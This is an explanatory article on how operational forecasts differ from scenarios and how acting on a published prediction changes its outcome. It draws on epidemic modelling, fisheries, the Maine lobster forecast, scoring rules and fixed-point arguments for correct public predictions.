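# Operational forecasts and scenarios: how acting on a prediction changes the outcome predicted

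## Forecasts, scenario projections and scenarios

A forecast is what the forecaster expects to happen, best given as a probability. A scenario is a description of one way the future might go, which people use to think through or test their plans. Health agencies, fisheries managers and companies rely on both. When readers can still influence events, a forecast may turn out wrong because it prompted someone to act. A scenario is conditional, so if the future it describes never arrives, that need not mean anyone made a mistake.

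A warehouse manager might receive two documents about the future. In the first, the stock planner estimates a 70% chance that the warehouse will run out of its best-selling product next week. In the second, the strategy team describes four ways the market could look in ten years, without assigning a probability to any of them. In one, a large competitor has moved in, and in another, most customers buy directly from the factory.

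The manager must decide within days how to respond to the planner's forecast, and can place a rush order, bring in stock from another site or accept the risk. If the rush order arrives in time, the shelves stay full and the 70% looks too high in hindsight. The strategy team's document doesn't call for an order. The manager can use it to work out how the warehouse would fare in each of the four markets, and whether, say, a fifteen-year lease that suits one of them would be ruinous in another. The afternoon spent on this may be worthwhile even if none of the four markets comes about.

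### What the terms mean

Epidemic modellers produce both forecasts and scenario projections for the same health agencies, so they have had to distinguish them carefully. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) defines forecasts as unconditional predictions. Scenario projections estimate what would happen if certain conditions held, and modellers usually do not estimate how likely those conditions are. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) describes the difference as "what will happen" versus "what would happen if", but adds that there is no clear dividing line between the two.

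The line is blurred partly because every forecast also rests on assumptions. The planner's 70% assumes something about whether the supplier's drivers will strike. Runge and colleagues explain that the distinction depends on how the modeller treats the uncertainty in those assumptions. A forecaster accounts for it in a single answer, while someone making scenario projections selects the conditions of interest and gives a separate answer for each.

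Suppose the planner thinks the warehouse has a 90% chance of running out if the strike goes ahead and a 40% chance if it does not. These are two scenario projections. If the planner also puts the chance of a strike at 60%, they combine into a forecast:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

Runge and colleagues argue that modellers can turn scenario projections into a forecast in this way, provided that the scenarios together cover all the important uncertainty and somebody is willing to state how likely each one is. In practice, people are often unwilling to do this or have no need to. Runge and colleagues reviewed 17 rounds of scenarios from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a collaboration that has collected projections from several modelling teams since December 2020. The Hub designed none of these rounds to be turned into a forecast.

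A scenario is also different from a scenario projection, though people often use one word for both. In the warehouse example, the strike is the scenario and the 90% is the projection. In climate science, the "shared socio-economic pathways" are scenarios that differ notably in their carbon emissions, and climate models project what the climate would do under each. Scenarios can also stand alone, with no model and no numbers, like the strategy team's four markets.

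Forecasts and scenario projections tend to cover different lengths of time. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, set up in April 2020, collected predictions of cases, hospital admissions and deaths one to four weeks ahead, while the Scenario Modeling Hub's projections covered 12 to 52 weeks. Howerton and colleagues explain that over longer periods, human behaviour and the arrival of new variants become so uncertain that modellers do better to state their assumptions about them openly. The difference in length is only a convention, so a prediction for ten years ahead is still a forecast if it has no conditions attached.

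Epidemic modellers don't all use these terms in the same way. In the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London uses "projection" for an extrapolation in which present conditions stay constant, and "scenario" for one in which they change. In *Weighted ensemble learning outperforms statistical, machine-learning, and deep-learning models for varicella forecasting*, which covers chickenpox in the Chinese city of Nanjing, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) reserve "forecast" for predictions that they could check against data they had held back. They call their figures for 2026 and 2027 "projections" because nobody can check them yet and because they assume that past patterns continue. Under Runge and colleagues' definition, these figures would not be forecasts either, but only for the second reason, since the uncertainty ranges leave out changes such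 as a faster rollout of the two-dose vaccine.

*Mathematical modelling for pandemic preparedness in Canada* (Ogden, Acheson and colleagues, 2024) recalls that some politicians, journalists and members of the public mistook early COVID-19 scenarios for forecasts. When the worst case did not happen, because governments had brought in public health measures, some people concluded that the modelling had been wrong and the danger of the disease exaggerated.

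The word "operational" also has no settled meaning. *Rare bird forecast*, a study that used weather data to predict sightings of an Arctic gull, applies it to forecasts from an institution, usually a government agency, that runs an ongoing, supported and time-critical service. At the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a working group spent much of 2024 trying to agree on what the word meant for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, with representatives of different offices each writing a definition and then comparing them. The resulting definition, set out by Vierra, Bolser and colleagues (2024) in *Defining Operational for Uncrewed Systems (UxS)*, depends on the needs of the end user, so the same technology can be operational for one purpose and not for another. The word does not imply a short horizon either, since *Ecological forecasts for marine resource management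 during climate extremes* uses "operational forecast systems" for tools that look between half a month and eleven and a half months ahead.

The type of institution matters less to how forecasts change outcomes than who receives the forecast and when. Here, an operational forecast is one issued, usually repeatedly, to people who can act on it before the event. Examples include the planner's Monday message and the forecasts in FluSight, the influenza forecasting exercise of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) uses FluSight as a case study. In the 2023–2024 season, modelling teams submitted forecasts every Wednesday for hospital admissions in 53 places, up to three weeks beyond the current week.

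### Forecasts that can change their own events

*Facing the Forecaster's Dilemma* (Record and Pershing, 2021) describes the usual assumption in the natural sciences that a forecast has no direct bearing on the event it predicts. An astronomer's prediction does not affect a lunar eclipse, and a forecast of rain does not make rain more or less likely. The paper contrasts these examples with an epidemic, where an alarming forecast can lead a government to impose a lockdown, which can stifle the epidemic. Without the forecast, the lockdown might have come too late.

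A forecast can change the outcome it predicts only if human action can affect that particular outcome. Knowing whether the forecast concerns weather, animals or people is not enough to determine this. Record and Pershing note that a jellyfish forecast may keep swimmers out of the water but probably makes no difference to the jellyfish. It could, however, change the number of people who get stung. Similarly, a rain forecast can easily change how many people get wet, but it cannot change the rainfall.

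The best-known account of predictions that bring about their own events is *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948). Merton describes an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound and has much of its money readily available. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent. Some depositors believe it and queue to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens others, and by the end of the next day the bank has failed. No bank can repay all its depositors at once, so its survival had depended on their belief that they could get their money. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads to new behaviour, which then makes the false belief come true. People who spread the rumour can then cite the bank's failure as proof that they were right from the start.

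In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) breaks a bank run into steps. One depositor believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws money. That withdrawal leads a second depositor to believe and do the same, and the two withdrawals together lead a third to follow. Each withdrawal makes the next more likely, until the bank really is insolvent. Biggs also notes that Merton's requirement that the belief be false at the start is hard to apply in some cases, because there is no clear fact for the belief to contradict. The better test is whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else.

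That test is especially useful for probability forecasts. If an analyst gives a shaky bank a 40% chance of failing, it is hard to say in what sense the forecast is false when it is published, but much easier to ask whether publishing it raised the chance of failure. A self-fulfilling forecast is therefore one whose publication makes the predicted outcome more likely, whether or not the forecast was initially mistaken.

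Merton had dealt with the opposite case in a 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, and in a footnote to the 1948 essay he called it the "suicidal prophecy". People hear the prediction, change what they do, and the prediction fails. The more common term now is a self-defeating forecast, meaning one whose publication makes the predicted outcome less likely. Despite the negative name, this is often what everyone wanted. The planner's stock forecast is self-defeating if the manager places the rush order, and the company is better off.

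Predictions can change outcomes in nature as well as in human affairs. Record and Pershing observe that yearly forecasts of the size of fish stocks change how much people fish, and so how many fish die. Merton thought that only human affairs responded to predictions in this way. That is too strict, although he was right that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

### How to score a probability forecast

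If stock does not run out next week, the planner's 70% forecast was not necessarily bad, because it allowed a 30% chance of that outcome. A single outcome is very little evidence about whether a probability was right, so a fair judgement needs many forecasts. One measure of their quality is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, they happen about 30% of the time.

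Suppose the planner tests the method for 20 weeks without showing anyone the forecasts. In ten of those weeks the planner forecasts a 70% chance that stock will run out, and it runs out in seven of them. In the other ten the planner forecasts 20%, and stock runs out in two. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but so are those of a colleague who writes 45% every week, because stock ran out in nine of the 20 weeks. The planner's forecasts are more useful because they separate the riskier weeks from the safer ones, which calibration alone does not measure.

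The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. For yes-or-no events, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who was always certain and always right would score 0. A 70% forecast that stock will run out scores 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it does not. Over the 20 weeks, the planner's average is 0.185 and the colleague's is about 0.248.

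The Brier score is also an example of a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters who cannot affect the event do best, on their own expectations, by reporting what they really believe. To see why, let *p* be the probability that the forecaster believes and *q* the probability that the forecaster reports. The score the forecaster should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

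Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A planner who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a score of 0.21. Reporting 90% to sound more decisive raises it to 0.25, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the company scored the planner on the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, the expected score would be 0.42 for an honest 70% and 0.30 for a dishonest 100%, so the planner would do better to exaggerate.

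Calibration applies to quantities as well as to yes-or-no events. Modellers often give a range that they think has a 95% chance of containing a future value, such as next month's number of cases, and a reviewer can count how often such ranges turn out to be right. Howerton and colleagues did this for the Scenario Modeling Hub, using only the weeks in which a scenario's assumptions had stayed close to reality. For COVID-19 cases, the 95% ranges from the combined models contained the true number 79% of the time. The typical individual model's ranges contained it only 40% of the time, a sign of serious overconfidence.

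Ordinary scoring assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. In the algebra above, *p* stays the same whatever *q* the forecaster reports. That is true of an eclipse, and it was true of the warehouse while the planner kept the forecasts private, but not once the manager reads them. The chance of running out may be 70% if the manager does nothing and 10% after a rush order, and the manager uses the forecast to decide whether to order. Because *p* now depends on *q*, the proof that honesty gives the best expected score no longer applies.

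### The loop from one forecast to the next

An operational forecast is therefore one step in a loop. The planner issues a forecast, the manager makes a decision, and the decision leads to an action such as the rush order. At the end of the week, someone scores the forecast by comparing it with the outcome, which is either full or empty shelves. The planner may use the score to adjust the method for the next forecast. The score may also affect the next decision, because a manager who has seen several alarms followed by full shelves may stop paying attention to them.

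The loop can break at any point. In *Iteratively forecasting biological invasions with PoPS*, a paper on the spread of pests and plant diseases, Jones, Jones and colleagues (2021) note that resource managers rarely build forecasting systems into their decisions, even systems they helped to design. A forecast that isn't used has no effect, so ordinary scoring works well. Action can also come too late to make a difference. With scenario projections, the loop usually breaks at the scoring step because, as Kerr and colleagues point out, reality is unlikely ever to meet all of a scenario's assumptions. When the loop is completed, the planner has a record of a 70% forecast and a full warehouse, and has to decide what, if anything, to change.

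## Lead time and response time: when action can arrive before the event

The planner's forecast can keep the shelves full only if the manager believes the 70% and places the rush order, the order is large enough to cover the week's demand, and the lorry arrives before the stock runs out. If any of these conditions fails, the outcome is the same as if the planner had not shared the forecast.

The first obstacle to acting on a forecast is sometimes that people don't believe it. Hobday, Hartog and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical considerations and unanticipated consequences associated with ecological forecasting for marine resources*, review seven forecasting systems that they helped to build for fishing, fish farming and conservation in the United States and Australia. People who received the seasonal forecasts often told the researchers things like "I don't want to know everything about the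 future". Some fishers were confident that they could cope with a changeable sea, and may have seen forecasts as helping less skilled competitors.

Even a forecast that everyone believes may come too late. Its lead time runs from its issue to the event, and the response time runs from its issue to the moment when action taken on it affects the outcome. Suppose the planner issues a forecast on Monday that stock will run out on Friday evening, which gives a lead time of a little over four days. The manager reads it on Tuesday and gets approval for the extra cost on Wednesday, and the supplier delivers two days later, on Friday morning, just in time. If approval takes until Friday, the stock arrives on Sunday, when the shelves have been empty since Friday evening.

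Most of the delay in the second case comes from the company's own procedures. Response time includes all the time between the forecast and its effect, including days when a message sits unread or people argue about who should pay.

### Which forecasts leave enough time

Record and Pershing compare marine forecasts by plotting how far ahead each one predicts against how quickly the whole system, meaning people and nature together, responds. If managers cut fishing quotas within a month but the fish need five years to recover, a forecast of fish numbers has a response time of about five years.

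When the response takes much longer than the lead time, a forecast has little or no effect on its own outcome, and many more forecasts will be issued before anything changes. When the response takes about as long as the lead time or less, the forecast can affect its outcome, but other factors may still prevent this. For example, a jellyfish forecast will not affect the jellyfish, however early it comes.

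Slow responses still affect later outcomes. If the warehouse's orders take three weeks to arrive, Monday's forecast cannot change what happens on Friday, but an order placed three weeks ago can. The planner can include that order in the new forecast because it is already in the company's records. This is easier than accounting for the response to the new forecast, which has not happened yet.

Long-range forecasts for protected species leave a lot of time for action. In the United States, managers use forecasts of a marine mammal population to calculate how many deaths from human causes it can withstand. The calculation includes a factor between zero and one, and managers who see a dire forecast can set it to zero, which in theory allows no such deaths. They can change the factor at the next review, long before the end of the forecast period, so the decision has time to alter the population's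 course. Record and Pershing think this may have happened with the North Atlantic right whale.

Other forecasts for protected species look only a few days ahead, and usually predict where the animals will be rather than how many there are. In Delaware Bay, on the US east coast, one system estimates the risk of encountering Atlantic sturgeon today and over the next three days. Fishers have good reason to avoid sturgeon, which damage their gear and make them lose working days. The forecasters first relied on online maps, but fishers at sea had trouble seeing them, so the forecasters also sent text messages. Hobday and colleagues describe this as a matter of fair access. Texting also shortens the response time, since a skipper who gets the warning at sea can still set the nets somewhere else.

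Forecasts are usually less accurate at longer lead times. Salmon farmers in Tasmania receive forecasts of water temperature because hot summers endanger their fish. For the warmest third of conditions, the forecasts' accuracy was above 80% for the month just starting, but was reported only as above 50% at three months ahead. A farmer who needs two months to prepare has to decide using a less accurate forecast, because the most accurate one arrives too late.

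Waiting for a better forecast can also go wrong. In June 2018, crab fishers off Washington State hauled up traps full of dead crabs after oxygen levels near the seabed fell. A January forecast had shown that this might happen, but the April forecast had not, even though past performance suggested it would be more reliable. One bad year doesn't show that people should ignore later forecasts, but anyone who had waited for the April forecast before deciding would have lost three months and found no warning in it.

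### The event and its consequences

Record and Pershing place toxic algae on both sides of their comparison. They point out that a forecast of a harmful bloom might lead officials to close a fishery but would not affect the bloom itself. A few lines later, they list short-range forecasts of toxic algae among those that could change their own outcomes.

Acting on a forecast can change the harm an event causes without changing the event itself. Closing a shellfish bed does nothing to the algae in the water, but it can prevent people from being poisoned. A hurricane warning doesn't affect the wind, but it changes the number of deaths. A forecaster who predicts the concentration of algae can compare the forecast with water samples and ignore the closure. One who predicts the number of poisonings has to consider whether and how soon officials will close the beds, and whether people will obey.

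A forecaster can sometimes avoid the difficulty by predicting only the hazard. Such a forecast is easier to check but leaves out what most people want to know. An official deciding whether to evacuate a town cares about the wind mainly because of what it will do to the people there.

The rules under which people act can also determine what a forecast changes. Hobday and colleagues describe two Australian systems that predicted where fish would be. The first helped commercial crews find southern bluefin tuna. The fishery's catch is capped, so the forecasters were not worried that the system would lead to overfishing. But crews found the fish sooner and spent fewer days at sea, where they earned more than on land, so their total wages fell. Hobday and colleagues add that this loss may be overstated, since the companies generally had other work for the crews.

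The second system predicted the location of dolphinfish for recreational anglers, who had no overall catch limit, so the forecast could have helped them take too many. At first the researchers published only the latitude where the fish were likely to be, so that nobody could use the forecast to find a particular spot. After a successful one-year trial they stopped the forecasts, because they did not want to run a fish-finding service without controls on overfishing. The two systems' forecasts were similar, but only the dolphinfish forecast was likely to affect how many fish were left in the sea.

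### A simulated epidemic

In an epidemic, it is harder to separate the event from its consequences, because the infections that forecasters predict are also what people try to prevent. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* (Record and Pershing, 2020) uses a simulation to examine how much difference a forecast makes when people respond to it, and how quickly they have to respond.

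The starting point is the standard SIR epidemic model, which divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected or removed. Removed people have either recovered and become immune or died. At each moment, the rate of new infections equals the contact rate multiplied by the susceptible share of the population and by the infected share. Infected people move into the removed group at a steady rate.

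Record and Pershing set the contact rate to 1 and the removal rate to 0.1, so each infected person infects about ten others at the start. The simulation begins with one person in a thousand infected. If nobody changes their behaviour, the epidemic peaks with about 67% of the population infected at once.

In the standard model the contact rate stays the same throughout. Record and Pershing added an equation that lets it move gradually towards a target, which falls as the infection level rises:

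target contact rate = 1 − 0.8 × (infection level)²

The infection level is a share of the population. The target is 1, meaning life goes on as normal, when there are no infections, and it would fall to 0.2 if everyone were infected. The response rate *r* sets how quickly people move towards the target. A response rate of 0.1 corresponds to a response time of about ten time units.

They then ran two versions. In one, people responded to the current level of infection. In the other, people responded to a forecast of the peak, which the model kept recalculating as if the contact rate would stay at its present value.

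With no response, about 67% of the population was infected at the peak. This fell to about 62% when people responded quickly to current infections and about 59% when they responded quickly to the forecast, relative reductions of about 8% and 12%.

The formula for the target contact rate shows why the forecast helps. When 10% of the population is infected, people who look only at current infections aim for a contact rate of 0.992, which is almost no change. By the time infections are high enough to alarm them, the epidemic is well under way. People who respond to the forecast see a predicted peak of 67% from the beginning and aim for 0.64.

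Speed mattered in both versions. When people responded to current infections, a response rate below about 0.1 made no notable difference to the peak, and the benefit appeared abruptly above that rate. With these settings, an epidemic that nobody responds to peaks after roughly ten time units, so the threshold is close to the point at which the response time equals the time available. When people responded to the forecast, a rate of 0.1 already achieved most of the reduction, because they had a reason to start changing their behaviour earlier, although they changed it no faster.

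Record and Pershing also tested wrong forecasts, multiplying the predicted peak by factors from 0.4 to 1.6. Overestimates lowered the peak further than accurate forecasts did and gave people more time to respond, while underestimates led to a higher peak and left less time. For example, a forecast of half the true peak gives an initial target of 0.91 instead of 0.64, so people see little need to change. When the response was very slow, errors in either direction had little effect.

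The simulation does not justify exaggeration by health agencies, because reducing contacts has no downside in it, so more alarm always looks better, and people go on believing the forecast however far it overshoots. In the two researchers' later ocean-forecasting model, inaccurate forecasts can lose their influence. The researchers also chose the formula for the target themselves. They supported it by showing that, across countries, government measures tended to be stricter where infections were closer to their highest level, but many other formulas would fit that pattern. They report that other settings changed the size of the effects and the threshold but not the general pattern. The finding about timing is easier to trust than the 8% or the 12%, because it follows from current infections being low early on, when there is still time to act.

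The simulation also assumes that people automatically believe the forecast. Record and Pershing observe that in 2020, early warnings of a possible pandemic failed to prompt early action in many places. A forecast made months ahead doesn't help people if they spend those months deciding whether to take it seriously.

### The Maine lobster forecast

A forecast can also affect something the forecaster was not trying to predict. In 2012 the Gulf of Maine was exceptionally warm, and lobster catches in Maine rose sharply in early June, almost a month earlier than usual. Processors and dealers could not handle so many lobsters at once, and the price collapsed. Pershing, Mills and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence for adaptation from the 2016 marine heatwave*, report that Maine's lobster fishers landed over 20% more than in the previous year but the catch was worth only 2% more. In Canada, where the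 spring catch had also been large, protesters blockaded imports from Maine.

State officials and some fishers asked researchers at the Gulf of Maine Research Institute whether anyone could have predicted this. The researchers found that water temperatures in March and April were a good guide to the start date of the summer rise in catches, normally around 1 July. In 2015 and 2016 they announced a forecast of that date in early March at the Maine Fishermen's Forum, an annual conference and trade show, and updated it weekly until mid-April.

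The waters were very warm again in early 2016. On 4 March the team predicted that catches would start to rise rapidly in early June. Its final forecast, issued about two months in advance, gave the date as 17 June. The rise began on 14 June, so the forecast was only three days off.

The industry still disliked it. The announcement happened to come at almost the same time as a large seafood trade show in Boston, where dealers negotiate many of the year's sales. The forecast predicted only when catches would rise, not how large they would be. But buyers who had seen the news coverage expected a repeat of 2012, and dealers told the researchers that they were getting lower prices than they had expected. Lobster prices normally rise in March, but that year they fell.

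The forecast had a lead time of three months before the start of the season, which depended largely on sea temperature. Buyers could change their offers within days, so the forecast could move the price long before anyone could check whether the date was right.

It is hard to say how much of the March fall the forecast caused. Hobday and colleagues, who include two members of the lobster team, treat the forecast's effect as real. The timing and the dealers' accounts support them, but there was no similar market without a forecast for comparison. Some buyers might also have noticed the warm water and remembered 2012 without the forecast.

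Prices later in the year are even harder to explain. Pershing and colleagues estimated the prices fishers could have expected from June onwards, given the May price and the size of the catch. They related each month's price to the previous month's and, where this improved the model, to the amount landed. They then simulated 5,000 possible price histories for each of the two warm years. In 2012, lower-than-expected prices cost fishers about $38 million, although the uncertainty range included a small gain. In 2016, prices were higher than expected and fishers earned an extra $108 million (95% range $54 million to $158 million). The whole Maine catch that year was worth $540 million.

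The forecast may have contributed to this. Dealers who expected a glut might have sold their stored lobsters cheaply in March and then had to buy more in the summer, which would have raised the price. In that case, the dealers lost money and the fishers gained. Pershing and colleagues call this speculation. Since 2012 the industry had also built new processing plants and paid for a marketing campaign, and demand had probably grown. Any of these could have kept prices up in 2016.

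Many fishers, meanwhile, thought the forecast had been wrong. It gave a single date for the whole state, which was hard to relate to what they saw in their own harbours. They also reported that, unlike in 2012, newly moulted lobsters had not arrived early. The official figures that showed the forecast to be accurate did not come out until 2017, the year the institute stopped publishing the forecast. New England News Collaborative's *Researchers Discontinue Annual Lobster Season Forecast After Complaints From Industry* lists the criticisms as the forecast's timing, accuracy and effect on prices.

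Hobday and colleagues also attribute the decision partly to the new processing plants, which made another glut less likely and an early warning less useful than it had been in 2012. They report that the industry proposed two compromises. One was to issue a forecast only when the season looked extremely early, since weekly updates gave journalists a new story every week even in a normal year. The other was to send the forecast only to certain parts of the industry. The researchers decided that publicly funded work should be open to everyone, and by then they had discovered users they had never thought of, such as companies that run food tours.

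Restricting the forecast might have protected some dealers, but it would also have let people who had the forecast trade against people who didn't. A better remedy would have been to make clear that an early season is not necessarily a large one. Even that might not have been enough, because many buyers knew the forecast only from news stories.

Lobster forecasts had a difficult history in Maine long before 2016. Bigelow Laboratory for Ocean Sciences' *Looking Back to Forecast the Future of Lobster* (2026) describes a study in *FACETS*, led by Nicholas Record, that uses old news reports, industry quotations, and records of catches and ocean conditions to trace how these forecasts developed and how people acted on them. Fishers who lived through predictions of collapse in the 1970s and 1980s are likely to be more sceptical of new forecasts, depending on how scientists present them. Such historical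 evidence can show how people reacted to a forecast, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would have done without one.

The study also points out that lobster forecasts inform decisions about boats, fishing effort and prices, which have very different response times. A dealer can change a price in an afternoon, while a fisher who buys a boat may pay for it over many years. The Gulf of Maine Research Institute asked people in the industry what information they needed and how they wanted to receive it as part of *Multi-scale Forecasts and Analyses for the Maine Lobster Fishery*, a project to provide forecasts for several time scales.

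### Agreeing on the response in advance

Forecasters can rarely extend the lead time without losing accuracy, but the people who use their forecasts can often shorten the response time, for example by deciding in advance how to act on a forecast. Some aid programmes do this for floods and droughts, under names such as "forecast-based financing" and "anticipatory action". The agency and its donors set money aside and agree on a trigger, such as a given probability of a severe flood, and on what will happen when a forecast reaches it.

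Suppose a river forecast gives ten days' warning of a flood. Without a plan, an aid agency might need four days to agree that the danger is real, five to raise money and three to distribute it. The cash would arrive two days after the flood. If the agency has already chosen the trigger, raised the money and listed the households, it needs only the three days for distribution. Families then have a week to buy food, move their animals or leave.

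The agency still has to decide where to set the trigger. If helping a household costs $50 and prevents $200 of losses when a flood comes, early aid pays for itself on average whenever the chance of a flood is above 25%. But if the forecasts are well calibrated, three out of four payments made at exactly 25% will go to people who are not flooded. A higher trigger wastes less money on false alarms, but the forecast may reach it too late for the agency to act.

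Droughts develop more slowly, and seasonal rainfall forecasts can give months of warning. The danger is that everyone waits for proof, and by the time a failed harvest confirms the drought, families may already have sold their animals. A trigger based on the rainfall forecast commits the agency to act while the drought is still uncertain.

Early aid does not affect the river or the rain, so researchers can't judge it by checking whether the flood came. They have to compare people who received aid early with similar people who received it later or not at all, and look at what each group ate, sold or borrowed.

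Fisheries managers face a similar problem when they set a catch target in advance and use a forecast to decide how long the season should be. If the season is short, waiting to count the catch may mean closing the fishery too late. *Leveraging statistical models to improve pre-season forecasting and in-season management* (2025) examines this for gag, a species of grouper popular with recreational anglers. Average catches from past years suggested that anglers would take 29 days to reach a hypothetical 2025 target of 233,000 pounds. The paper's new model estimated about 12 days, with an 80% range from less than one day to 21. By day 39, the simulated catch was nearly double the target, exceeding it by 223,000 pounds.

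The range is so wide that even a one-day season had a 20% chance of exceeding the target. Part of the difficulty is that anglers also respond to the season's length. If managers cut the season by half, people may fish more often on the remaining days, and the catch would then fall by less than half. The new model accounts for this response.

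## Whether a published forecast can be correct once people respond to it

The planner could try to allow for the manager's reaction. Suppose again that the chance of running out is 70% if the manager does nothing and 10% after a rush order. Publishing 70% prompts the order, so the forecast turns out too high. Publishing 10% reassures the manager, who orders nothing, and the chance returns to 70%. However often the planner corrects for the latest reaction, the new forecast produces another reaction. The economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) recall in *Reflexive Prediction* that this regress, which Oskar Morgenstern had discussed in 1928, led people to think that correct public predictions about society might be impossible.

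Revising the forecast to account for the manager's response seems never to make it correct here, because the manager either places the order or doesn't. If the response changes more gradually with the forecast, there is always a number that would be correct once published, although the planner may not be able to find it.

### The response function and the fixed point

A response function gives the actual chance of the event for each forecast that the planner might publish. Suppose the manager orders a little extra stock after a low forecast and a lot after a high one, so that

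actual chance of running out = 0.8 − 0.6 × published forecast

If the planner publishes 0%, the manager does nothing and the chance is 80%. If the planner publishes 100%, the manager orders as much as possible and the chance falls to 20%. A forecast is correct if the actual chance, after the manager has responded, equals the published one. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Here the fixed point must satisfy *q* = 0.8 − 0.6*q*, and the only solution is 0.5. When the planner publishes 50%, the manager orders just enough to make the chance 50%.

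A planner who doesn't know the formula might still reach 50% by publishing each new actual chance as the next forecast. If the first forecast is 80%, the actual chance is 32%. Publishing 32% gives 61%, publishing 61% gives 44%, and the next two values are 54% and 48%. Each error is 0.6 times the size of the previous one and in the opposite direction. After ten corrections, the forecast is within 0.2 percentage points of 50%.

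The same procedure fails if the manager responds more strongly. Suppose the actual chance is 1 − 1.2 × the published forecast, or zero where that would be negative. There is again one correct forecast, about 45.5%. But a planner who starts at 50%, which is slightly too high, gets 40%, then 52%, 38%, 55% and 34%. Each error is 1.2 times the previous one. Eventually the planner alternates between publishing 0% when the actual chance is 100% and publishing 100% when the actual chance is 0%.

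If the response is a straight line, publishing each outcome as the next forecast converges when a one-point change in the forecast moves the actual chance by less than one point, and diverges when it moves the chance by more. The planner can often prevent divergence by making smaller corrections. Even with the steeper response, publishing the midpoint between the last forecast and its outcome moves the forecast from 50% to 45% and then to 45.5%.

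The planner sees only full or empty shelves, although all of this supposes that the planner can see the actual chance. Measuring a chance of 32% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 84 weeks of publishing the same forecast to a manager whose habits never changed. A company with 84 similar warehouses could measure it in a week.

### Why a gradual response guarantees a correct forecast

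Two papers published in 1954 showed that a public prediction can be correct despite the regress. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* covers a market in which suppliers respond to a published price prediction. Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* covers polls that lead voters to join the winning side or help the losing one. Both papers relied on two conditions, as Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. The predicted quantity must have upper and lower limits, and the response must be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

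For a single probability, a graph can prove the result. The horizontal axis shows the published forecast, the vertical axis shows the actual chance once people have responded to it, and the diagonal marks where the two are equal. The actual chance can't be below 0 or above 1, so the response curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both papers used, extends this to many quantities at once, such as the chance of running out of each product in the warehouse.

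The proof does not require that the planner be able to reach the correct forecast by trial and error. With the steeper response in the warehouse, the corrections swing ever wider, but 45.5% remains a correct forecast. Roger Buck argued in *Philosophy of Science* in 1963 that a correct public prediction is possible provided that the series of corrected forecasts converges. Grunberg and Modigliani replied that this was a tempting misunderstanding of their theorem.

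The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists but doesn't identify it. To calculate it, the forecaster must know the whole response function, including how much people will believe the forecast. If the manager in the first example gives the forecasts only half as much weight, the actual chance becomes 0.8 − 0.3 × the published forecast, and the correct forecast rises from 50% to about 62%. If the planner overestimates the manager's trust and publishes 50%, the actual chance will be 65%. Palacio-Vera calls these information requirements stringent and points out that forecasters may never discover the correct prediction even when there is one.

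Grunberg and Modigliani were more optimistic. They concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is private prediction, meaning a forecast that nobody publishes. That makes sense if the forecaster understands the market well enough to include people's expectations. But an experienced planner might know a lot about lorries and demand without knowing much about how the manager interprets a percentage.

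Later economists found further limits. In 1964 Rothschild studied a farm market in which growers decide how much to produce before they know the price. Palacio-Vera reports that with perfect public predictions the price settled down in shrinking swings, provided the market was stable, but with imperfect predictions it never reached equilibrium. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a whole economy of people trading under uncertainty. He found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction could fail to exist unless the forecaster used only a very narrow class of data.

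No real response is strictly continuous, because people buy whole boxes and cast whole votes. This matters little when many people respond at different cut-offs. If a thousand shop managers each start ordering at a slightly different forecast, the overall response falls in a thousand small steps, and some forecast will be correct or very nearly correct. It becomes a problem when a single person makes the decision or everyone uses the same cut-off.

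### When no forecast is correct

Suppose the manager places a rush order only when the forecast chance of running out is above 50%, and the order always keeps the shelves full. Without the order, the chance of running out is 80%. Any forecast up to 50% is too low because the manager doesn't order, and any forecast above 50% is too high because the order reduces the chance to zero. The response curve jumps over the diagonal, so no forecast can be correct, even with a better model of the warehouse.

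The most accurate forecast available is 50%, which is 30 points too low. It is also a poor choice for the company because it is the highest forecast that does not lead to an order.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give an epidemic example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Officials impose social distancing only if the forecast probability of many COVID-19 cases is above one half. There are certain to be many cases without distancing and few with it, so no forecast probability is correct.

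A cut-off does not always rule out a correct forecast. If the chance of running out were 40% without an order, the planner could publish 40%, the manager would do nothing, and the forecast would be correct. The problem arises when the risk is high enough for the manager to order and the order brings it below the cut-off. The problem also disappears if the manager is less consistent and becomes gradually more likely to order as the forecast rises from 45% to 55%. The response is then continuous again, and a correct forecast exists within that range.

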